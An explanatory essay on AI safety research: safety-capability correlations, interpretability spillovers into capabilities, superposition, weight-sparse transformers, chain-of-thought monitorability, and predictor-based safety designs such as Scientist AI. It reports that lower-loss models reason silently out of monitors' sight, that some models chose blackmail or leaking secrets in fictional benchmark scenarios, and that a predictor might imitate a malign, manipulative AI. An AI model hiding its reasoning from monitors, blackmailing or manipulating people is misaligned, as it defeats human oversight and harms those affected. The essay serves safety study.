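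A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with capability. If bigger models repeat fewer misconceptions, that is an improvement, and Ren and colleagues conclude only that safety researchers should work on problems that scale won't solve. The correlation also doesn't give the ratio that the second standard requires. Two safety measures could both have a correlation of 0.8 with capability, even if one rises by 2 points for every 10 points of capability and the other by 8. To judge a new method, a researcher needs to know the slope of the line relating safety to capability and check whether the method ends up above that line.

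Later studies suggest that "points of safety" don't lie on a single scale. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a single underlying ability explained 47% of the variance in 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks, and three abilities explained 77%. A method could therefore gain 3 points on one kind of safety and lose 3 on another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found one such trade-off in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, where models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

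Desai and colleagues tested 53 models and kept 48 benchmarks for their main analysis. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, and for privacy and unsafe behavior the correlation with capability was strongly negative. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

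Other studies find almost no relationship between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' tendency towards dangerous behavior in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of about 0.10 between capability and safety. It measured capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the response they prefer. Ren and colleagues had tested the same ratings as a measure of alignment, so even which benchmarks measure capability and which measure safety is open to dispute.

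Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how easily a small sample can mislead. They found a strong trade-off between two agent-safety scores among seven models (correlation −0.64), but it vanished among 18 (+0.02). About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Models that scored higher on knowledge tests also tended to do better at agentic tasks (+0.60), but knowledge scores had no consistent relationship with safety. In one set of 21 models, those with more knowledge were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety), but the correlation weakened to −0.16 in a set of 40.

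Wang and colleagues also found that models from different companies could have similar knowledge scores but very different safety scores. This suggests that developers' choices affect safety, although the study can't show which ones do. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. This is good evidence that some research can pass the second standard, but the gain came from post-training, not from a better way to predict.

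### An interpretability finding that lowered the loss

Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so the evidence on its capabilities externalities comes mostly from individual cases. The best known is an architecture called H3, which Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to improve state space models. These networks process a text while updating a compact memory, so the computation they need grows almost in proportion to the text's length. In a Transformer, a mechanism called attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models needed less computation for long texts but predicted language less well.

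To find out why, Fu and colleagues used tasks based on Anthropic's interpretability research on induction heads. These are parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will follow again. In one of the tasks, associative recall, the model sees a sequence such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and has to answer 2, because 2 came after the first a. Existing state space models did badly at such tasks. They seemed unable to remember a token that came after a particular event or to compare tokens from different parts of the text.

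H3 adds both. One memory shifts its contents one step at a time, which keeps recent tokens available. When the network reads the 2, it multiplies this memory with the current input, which passes the 2 on only if the token before it was *a*. A second memory then stores the 2 for the rest of the sequence. When another *a* appears, a second multiplication outputs the stored 2 as the answer.

The table compares small two-layer networks on the two artificial tasks and networks of about 125 million parameters on web text. The last column converts the reported perplexities into bits per token.

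| Network | Induction task | Associative recall | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 4.64 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 4.58 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 4.39 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 4.36 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 4.29 |

H3 nearly matched the Transformer, and the hybrid with two attention layers beat the Transformer by 0.07 bits per token. Hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters also had lower losses than Transformers and could generate text 2.4 times as fast. Part of the speed came from new code that used the hardware better, and this code had nothing to do with induction heads. But the path from the interpretability finding to the lower loss is unusually clear, because researchers found out how a Transformer does something, tested whether another network could do it, and built the missing part.

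### The debate over publishing

In 2023, AI safety researchers argued over whether such cases were a reason to keep interpretability research private. The LessWrong post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* judged that H3 and a successor, Hyena, would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, but took them as proof that the worry was more than theoretical. In the comments, a co-author of an earlier post on publishing replied that other teams had also credited interpretability for their improvements, but that, as far as the co-author knew, none of those improvements had lasted as models grew.

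On this view the spillovers are close to zero. Defenders of publishing added that very few people worked on interpretability compared with capabilities, so anything that helped interpretability grow was likely to improve the balance. One critic answered that interpretability had produced equally few lasting improvements in alignment, and that more papers had tried to use it for capabilities. If both gains are near zero, the ratio between them is not very informative.

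The same critic argued that capabilities researchers would get more out of any new insight because their problem is easier and more of them are working on it. Another commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow, because if there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more may add little, while the first workable way to align them could be enormously valuable.

The claim of near-zero spillovers also depends on what counts as interpretability. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, counts any careful analysis of how networks learn and behave. By that definition, the spillovers go back to 2013, when two researchers used a method for explaining image classifiers to build a record-breaking classifier. Potts also lists BASED, another language architecture inspired by induction heads, and register tokens, which improved Transformers for images.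 The most lasting example is probably work on how Transformers represent the position of each token, which helped make today's very long contexts possible. These cases make the claim hard to defend for interpretability in the broad sense. The claim is more plausible for attempts to work out a network's exact mechanisms, although H3's ideas fed into Mamba, which has rivaled Transformers in some comparisons.

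Potts is more doubtful about the benefits for safety. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree, people noticed the problem from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, neither step relied on understanding the network's internal mechanisms. Potts still favors a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because behavioral tests may stop being enough.

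Keeping the research private would also have drawbacks. Interpretability consists partly of software tools, which get better when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. One participant in the debate thought it would be worth having capabilities six months further along after five years if everyone could easily look inside their models. That outcome might well pass the second standard, though Soares's objection about lost time would still apply.

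In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares supported interpretability research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But Soares expected it to produce serious capability gains before researchers understood models well enough to make them safe, and thought they should start sharing results privately before then. They could still share them within a network of people who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

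Other researchers went further and doubted that the two kinds of progress could be separated at all. Suppose someone understood AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, so well that they could write out its method by hand as an ordinary program. They would know far more about what it might do wrong, and would probably also know how to build a better player. If that is right, spillovers may have been small so far only because interpretability hasn't yet explained much, and they could grow as interpretability succeeds.

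## Whether better predictors are easier or harder to understand

Understanding a network may help people improve it, but there is also a hopeful argument that improving a network's predictions might make it easier to understand. A program that forecasts the weather can save many bits by treating a storm as one object with a position and a speed, instead of tracking every patch of air separately. People have a word for storms for much the same reason. If the shortest description of the world uses concepts that people already have, training a network to compress better should push it towards those concepts, and researchers should be able to find them inside it.

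But loss depends only on a network's predictions. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized a general version of this problem, which is that two theories can predict exactly the same observations and still have completely different structures. So the hopeful argument needs a reason why good predictors would learn the same concepts.

### Concepts that different predictors must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, supply a reason for one kind of concept. They imagine two predictors, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each of them explains the connection between the observations with a latent, which is a variable that nobody observes directly. Alice's latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

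- Mediation: given Λ, the two observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0. Here H is the number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain.

Their main example is a container of gas at equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two separate chunks of the gas. Either one is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, and given the temperature, X₁ provides practically no information about X₂. Temperature is therefore at least approximately a natural latent.

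Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent must contain it. Bob's latent has to fully explain the connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain everything they have in common. That includes Alice's latent, since either X₁ or X₂ alone reveals it. Bob may also keep track of every molecule in the first chunk, but his latent must include the temperature.

Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ trivially explains any dependence between X₁ and X₂, so X₁ must determine Alice's latent. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's latent too, which gives the redundancy condition.

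The result still holds approximately with small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats the experiment. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, except when the bias is very close to 1/2. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

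Natural latents relate to compression because a natural latent is the least information that explains the connection. A network with limited room to pass information from one part of a text to another would therefore do well to store the natural latent and leave out the rest. Wentworth and Lorell expect this but don't present it as a theorem, and their paper contains no experiments on networks.

The theorem also doesn't establish everything the hopeful argument assumes. Natural latents don't always exist, and an exact one exists only if the two observations share some value with certainty and are otherwise independent. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions, which people and language models don't do. It also doesn't limit how much computation it takes to translate one latent into the other. Bob's latent could be a scrambled version of Alice's that is easy to produce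 but practically impossible to unscramble, like the hashes on Yudkowsky's web page. It would still determine hers, but that wouldn't help anyone read it.

### Whether networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell point to experiments as evidence that networks end up with similar concepts. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that the input produces inside the network. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give pictures to the first and their captions to the second. They then check whether pictures with similar representations in the vision model have captions with similar representations in the language model.

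*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of this similarity rise with the size of the networks, even if the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, because when each input is represented by many numbers and there are few inputs, some of the numbers will line up by chance. In the paper's data, some representations had eight times as many numbers as there were pictures. The other cause is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

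To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the whole score many times. They then set the zero point at τ, the level that only 5% of such scores exceed:

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

If two networks score 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. The table shows how strongly a language model's similarity to vision models rose with its capability, across 204 pairs of models and 1,024 pictures.

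| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall structure | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | Each input's 10 closest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable language models therefore match vision models better on which things are close to each other. They don't match on how close those things are, and most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure disappears. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that this contrast is hard to interpret, because the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

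The networks' agreement about neighbors supports the hopeful argument, but it doesn't show that people can understand the networks. Two networks could share a concept that no person has ever had, or share a familiar concept but store it in a form that is very hard to find.

### Why networks pack features together

Inside a network, each token is represented by a list of m numbers, or a point in a space with m dimensions. Researchers often think of a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, so a network that represents more than m features must let some of the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

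The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if they are identical. Three directions spread evenly around a flat circle are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2 and a squared overlap of 1/4. For any number ν of directions in m dimensions, there is a limit on how small the squared overlaps can be:

1. Put all the dot products into a square table with ν rows and ν columns. The diagonal holds each direction's product with itself, which is 1, so it adds up to ν.
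2. The table has at most m nonzero eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes), because the directions lie in only m dimensions. The eigenvalues also add up to ν.
3. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. That total is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, so it is at least m · (ν/m)² = ν²/m.
4. The diagonal accounts for ν of this. The other ν(ν − 1) entries share at least ν²/m − ν, so their average square is at least

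(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

For three directions in two dimensions, this gives 1/4, as on the circle. For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, it gives 0.00098, very close to 1/m. Random directions have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m, so when features far outnumber dimensions, the best arrangement is hardly better than a random one.

Overlap causes interference, because anything that reads one feature also picks up a little of the others. Networks can tolerate this because most features are absent most of the time. Suppose two features share a single number h, one pushing it up and the other pushing it down. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in only 1 in 10,000. A reader that takes positive values of h as the first feature and negative values as the second is then almost always right. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition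 in Neural Networks* that the type of reader matters a great deal. A purely linear reader, which can only rescale h and add a constant, misses at least half of the variation in each feature.

A person looking at h would see a number that responds to two unrelated things. In a large network, a single neuron may respond to many. (This can happen without superposition too, if the features lie at right angles to each other but not along the neurons.)

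### Superposition and falling loss

Scaling laws describe how loss falls as networks grow, but they don't explain why. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that superposition is a large part of the explanation. They studied a tiny network that compresses n features into m dimensions and then recovers them. Some features occur much more often than others, as words do. They adjusted weight decay to make the network use more or less superposition on the same data.

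With little superposition, a network of width m represents roughly the m most common features well and leaves out the rest, so its error depends on how often the omitted features occur. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, where α is above 1, the error falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the error by only 13%.

With strong superposition, the network represents all the features and its errors come from interference. When feature j is present, the output for feature i picks up an amount proportional to their overlap. The squared error is proportional to the squared overlap, which is about 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the error, and this held for a wide range of feature frequencies. (If the frequencies fall very steeply, the error falls even faster.)

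Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition and losses consistent with the same 1/m rule. A rough calculation shows that the rule also fits other evidence. A network's parameter count, p, grows roughly as its number of layers times the square of its width, m. If developers increase the layers in proportion to the width, p grows as m³, so an error proportional to 1/m is also proportional to 1/p^(1/3). That exponent of 0.33 is fairly close to the 0.290 that Tan and colleagues fitted to 80 base models.

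The small network's results may not carry over to language models, because it has no Transformer layers, it copies its input instead of predicting the next token, and the researchers supply its features ready-made. In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe superposition as a proposed explanation of scaling laws. They also warn that the number of features that fit into a layer depends on how the features are read out, how their values are distributed and how much error is acceptable, so results that seem to conflict often rest on different assumptions. A match between one exponent in a toy model and one in real models is suggestive, but other theories also predict power laws.

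If the account is right, it counts against the hopeful argument in one important case. Among the small networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower error. Training for better prediction would therefore push a network's features to overlap, whether or not people would recognize the individual features.

The effect of making a network wider is less clear. Each pair of features overlaps less, which should make them easier to separate. But in the small network, the number of strongly represented features grew roughly as m²/2 until it included them all, so the number of features per dimension also rose. A researcher would face less interference but have many more features to find.

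People who work on frontier models don't seem to expect better predictors to be understandable without extra work. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) calls training a compressor a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than designing software from scratch. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow.

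### Networks with most of their connections removed

If superposition makes networks hard to read, one remedy is to train a network that can't use much of it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing nearly all of a Transformer's weights, the parameters that connect its parts, to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so it can't spread a concept across hundreds of others.

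The researchers trained their networks to predict Python code in the ordinary way, except that after every update they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They kept nearly all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the share over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the neurons to be active at a time.

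To measure how understandable the result was, they wrote 20 small tasks in which the network has to choose between two possible next tokens. For example:

- close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, to match the one that opened it
- close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply it is nested
- treat a variable as a set or as text, depending on how an earlier line defined it
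- open a file for reading or for writing, judging by its name
- put a colon after "while True" but start a new line after "return True"

For each task, a search procedure looked for the smallest circuit, measured by number of connections, that could still do the task to a fixed standard. A circuit is a part of the network. The procedure froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, so that the rest of the network carried no information about the particular input.

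The sparse network's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those of an ordinary network with similar loss. They were sufficient for the task and also necessary, since performance collapsed when the researchers disabled only the circuit.

#### Two circuits in detail

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely:

1. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
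2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the "any quotation mark" signal to find where the string began.
3. The head copies the "double or single" signal from there to the end of the string, and the network outputs the matching mark.

The parts involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues hope researchers could find such a circuit by following connections alone, without knowing the task beforehand.

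The bracket circuit led to a better test of understanding. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. In 10 tokens, the network can distinguish two open brackets from one because the averages are 0.2 and 0.1. But two open brackets in 100 tokens give an average of only 0.02, which looks like less nesting than one bracket in 10 tokens.

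From this, the researchers correctly predicted that the network would fail on long nested lists and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close one bracket too many. Ordinary networks of similar ability also failed on the long lists. Correctly predicting mistakes nobody has seen yet is good evidence of understanding, and much better evidence than a plausible account of what a neuron does.

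#### Loss against circuit size

A network with fewer nonzero weights has smaller circuits but predicts worse. When researchers made the network bigger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted better and its circuits shrank. The weights were spread across more neurons, so each neuron needed fewer of them. Training on more data also lowered the loss, but it generally made the circuits larger.

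These experiments come closest to directly answering whether better predictors are easier to understand, and the answer depended on how prediction improved. Circuits shrank as loss fell when the extra capacity was sparse, but they grew when the improvement came from more connections or more training.

#### Cost and limits

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fast at multiplying full tables of numbers and gain little speed when most entries are zero. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and frontier models are far larger. They expect sparse networks of this kind will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

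The circuits are also less tidy than the best example suggests. The researchers chose three that looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took about a day each. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so it would be hard to follow without knowing the task. On more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread across several nodes. Gao and colleagues admit that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

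Because a sparse frontier model would be too expensive to train, the researchers also tried using sparse networks to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary network, with "bridges" at each layer that translate between the two networks' internal states. Training rewarded combinations of some layers from one network and the remaining layers from the other for matching the ordinary network's output.

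They then took a string that began with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse network's "double or single" signal to "single". When they passed this change across the bridge, the ordinary network became much more likely to end the string with a single quotation mark. The same method made it more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker. These results are only a start, since they cover two simple tasks in a four-layer network, but they show that researchers can learn something true about an ordinary network from a sparse one.

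### What individual weights do

A circuit explains how a network does one task, but a weight in it may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether individual weights have one function across all of a network's training text. They set a weight to zero, noted which predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the word before is a verb of speaking".

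They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, those places account for 10%. This rule meets the first two requirements, because it recovers at least 75% and the other places account for at most 25%. To pass, it must also apply to no more than half of all positions and keep working on new text.

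| Network | Training text | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse network | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary network | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary network | Mixed text | 0.4% |

Drori's two networks make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and learned from the same stories. The share of explainable weights is about six times as high in the sparse network as in the other. Among the weights with the largest effects, roughly a quarter in each sparse network had a reliable rule. Testing on new text was important because 12% of Pythia's weights had passed the test on the text the rules came from.

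Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best network have no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The rules are far from a full explanation, but finding them takes no human effort per weight, so the method can be applied to a whole network.

### Whether sparse networks are differentially safe

A sparse network is much less capable than an ordinary one with the same budget, so training one doesn't advance the frontier of capability. If it improves safety at all, it meets the strictest standard, which requires that safety improve and capability not.

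The main doubt is how large the safety gain would be. A developer whose training run costs $100 million won't spend $10 billion or more on a more readable version of the same model. Nearly all of the benefit must therefore come from what people learn about ordinary networks by studying sparse ones. Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, and looking for the same mechanisms in larger models. They also suggest bridging a sparse model to a frontier model on a narrow but important subject, such as deception. Either could be very valuable, but no one has yet shown that the method works at that scale.

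Sparse networks would stop meeting the strictest standard if they came to need less compute than ordinary ones, because developers would then use the spare compute to build more capable models. Knowledge from the research can also improve capabilities even if nobody adopts the method. The research on induction heads helped to produce H3, and a clear account of how networks store features could be just as useful to someone designing a new architecture. Liu and colleagues' theory of superposition addresses both why networks are hard to read and how to lower the loss, and they say they expect their findings to inspire models that perform better with less computation.

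### Scoring explanations by their length

Most interpretability research tries to explain a trained network rather than change how it is trained. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each internal state of the first as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The best size for the dictionary is not obvious. A larger one usually needs fewer features for each state, which looks simpler, but it may do this by splitting one sensible concept into dozens of narrow ones.

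Minimum description length offers a way to decide. It treats the explanation as a message that has to let someone else reconstruct the network's internal states, and counts the bits for:

- the dictionary itself
- which features are present in each state, and how strongly
- any corrections needed to make the reconstruction accurate

Suppose each state consists of 1,000 numbers of 8 bits, there are 10 million states to explain, and the four explanations in the table are equally accurate. Naming one of 4,096 features takes 12 bits, naming one of about a million takes 20, and giving the feature's strength takes 8 more. Each dictionary entry takes 8,000 bits, and the dictionary's total size is divided by the number of states.

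| Explanation | Bits for the features in one state | Share of the dictionary | Total per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all 1,000 numbers | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| 4,096 features, 60 present | 1,200 | 3 | 1,203 |
| 1,048,576 features, 50 present | 1,400 | 839 | 2,239 |
| A separate feature for every state | 24 | 8,000 | 8,024 |

Counting only the features present would select the last explanation, which uses one feature per state and explains nothing. This is like hiding a copy of Wikipedia in the decompressor, and the same rule prevents both. Description length is also shorter for the dictionary of 4,096 features than for the one with a million, even though the larger one uses fewer features at a time. An MDL-based sparse autoencoder is one that researchers choose or train to minimize description length.

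The same idea can apply to weights. Gao and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Braun and colleagues that splits a network's weights into simple components to minimize "mechanistic description length". Here, an explanation is good if it uses few components to describe what the network does on each input and those components are simple.

But a short explanation isn't always one that people can follow. For example, the short program that could recreate AlphaZero's trained network doesn't explain why the network rates a particular move highly. Gao and colleagues' networks show a milder version of the problem. Specifying which weights are nonzero takes more bits in a bigger network, about 3.3 more per nonzero weight if there are ten times as many possible positions, so the description of the whole network got longer. Yet the bigger networks had smaller circuits, so a person has less to read for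 any one task.

The features in a short description also may not be the ones the network uses. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Measuring description length is a good way to guard against explanations that merely memorize, but researchers can show that an explanation is true only by changing a feature and checking what the network then does.

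### Reasoning that never appears in writing

At present, the easiest way to learn what a model is doing is often to read its chain of thought, the text some models write as they reason through a problem, rather than to examine its internals. A person or another program can check this text for signs of trouble, but this works only to the extent that the important reasoning appears in it.

Better prediction seems to weaken this kind of oversight. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models with lower loss are better at reasoning without writing anything down, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. draganover's post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower loss and this ability.

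OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. This is roughly what one would expect, because predicting the next token of a difficult proof well means doing some of the reasoning before the token appears. Training for lower loss therefore directly rewards silent reasoning. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, but a monitor can rely on the text much more when the model cannot solve the problem without it. OpenAI describes its measures as imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model.

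Developers can influence this trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a form of post-training that makes a model's written reasoning more informative about what it will do, and reports that it helps even with models whose reasoning had not been damaged. But developers have to add this training deliberately. A researcher who designs a better predictor, even one with tidier circuits, should expect the models built on it to do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning.

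## Predictors designed to have no goals

Another way to make a predictor safe is to give it no goals of its own, so people have less need to read its reasoning. One proposal does this by controlling what an ordinary language model predicts. A more ambitious one, Scientist AI, changes how developers train the predictor.

### Conditioning a predictive model

A model might be trained to predict what a security camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera will still show a diamond. The model may have inferred that the diamond is gone, but it outputs only a prediction of the image. Extracting what such a model has inferred is called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and it is still unsolved.

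*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could still use such a model safely. It treats a language model as a predictor with a very wide "camera", meaning the whole process that turns events into text on the internet and then into training data. A prompt serves as evidence that this camera has recorded certain text. The model infers what kind of world would produce that text and predicts what the camera would record next. For example, someone could condition the model on a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later. To answer well, the model has to work out what the researcher would have done in that year.

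People can condition the model only on observations, not on facts. A prompt can include a headline, but it can't guarantee that the headline is true, and even a web address attached to it could be fake. The model also infers the rest of the world in ways people may not expect. For example, a model that observes that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area might infer a move back home to family if it knows little about Hubinger, but an earthquake if it knows Hubinger grew up in the area.

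Hubinger and colleagues think that prediction is the easiest known objective to get a network to adopt, because it is simple. They hope for a predictor that makes each output the best prediction it can and never sacrifices one prediction to make later ones easier. Such a model wouldn't try to turn the world into a supercomputer to make better predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. They also list other things a language model could be, including a loose collection of heuristics and a deceptive agent seeking power. If a model is one of these, careful prompts offer much less protection.

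The most serious danger they identify is that the model may predict the output of another AI system without anyone realizing it. Suppose someone asks for a brilliant research paper from a future year. The model predicts that people will write 90% of that year's papers and AI systems 10%, and that 1 in 1,000 human papers and 1 in 10 AI papers will be this good. Out of 10,000 papers, people would write 9 of the brilliant ones and AI systems 100, so the model should give a probability of 92% to an AI author. It would then write what that AI would write, and if the AI was likely to be malign, the paper could be an attempt at manipulation.

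Asking for even better work makes the model more likely to predict text written by an AI. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want to condition the model on signs that a person wrote the text, and they expect this approach to reach only slightly superhuman abilities. The approach is fragile because an AI could fake any of these signs. It also fits base models best. Hubinger and colleagues count fine-tuning as a form of conditioning, but they are unsure whether a model still behaves as a predictor after reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily.

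### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants a predictor that doesn't imitate any author. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI around a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety.

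#### Separating claims from facts

Before training, a program sorts the data into two forms. It writes direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems as facts. It writes everything else as a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, it is true that the Flat Earth Society's website said the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, even though the claim is false. Whether the claim is true becomes a latent variable, and the Predictor has to give it a probability.

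Suppose a rumor has a 10% chance of being true. A blog has an 80% chance of reporting it if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If the blog reports it, the probability that it is true rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. If 100 other websites then copy the blog without checking, the probability should stay at 31%. An ordinary language model trained on all 101 pages learns to repeat the rumor.

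The factual form would also let someone ask whether the diamond is in the vault, rather than what the camera shows. But the data contain very few established facts about subjects such as people's intentions, so the Predictor would have to learn what "true" means mostly from mathematics and measurements and apply that meaning elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because one underlying fact that explains many reports is a shorter explanation than a separate cause for each, but they present this as an assumption that researchers need to test. The Predictor might instead learn that "x is true" means something like "well-informed people would say x", in which case it would be imitating people again.

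#### Approximating the posterior

The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here P₀ is a prior over possible causal models of the world, Dₙ is the dataset, and Pₙ(y | x) is the probability of statement y given x and all of the data. The prior favors models with short descriptions, so this method is closely related to Solomonoff induction. The training loss is zero only if the Predictor's answer to every question exactly matches the posterior probability. No computer can calculate that posterior in full, so a second network, the Explainer, suggests a few latent statements relevant to a question, and the system averages over them.

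Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.7 that a report's source is careful. It also gives a probability of 0.9 that the report is true if the source is careful, and 0.5 if not. Together, these answers imply that the report is true with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the Predictor gives 0.70 when asked directly whether the report is true, its answers are inconsistent, and training penalizes the mismatch.

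Current models already do fairly well at this without any such training. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the direct probability and for each part of the average, in separate conversations. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their averages by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate. Consistency is therefore useful, but it isn't unique to Scientist AI. It also isn't the same as honesty, since false answers can be consistent with each other.

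The target resembles Solomonoff's prior, so it raises Christiano's worry about agents hidden inside the best explanations of the data. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior containing a malicious agent would also predict the harm that agent would do, so the system would withhold its answers. This reply is good if the agent is part of the world being modeled, but weaker against Christiano's simulators, who would also control the answers to questions about harm.

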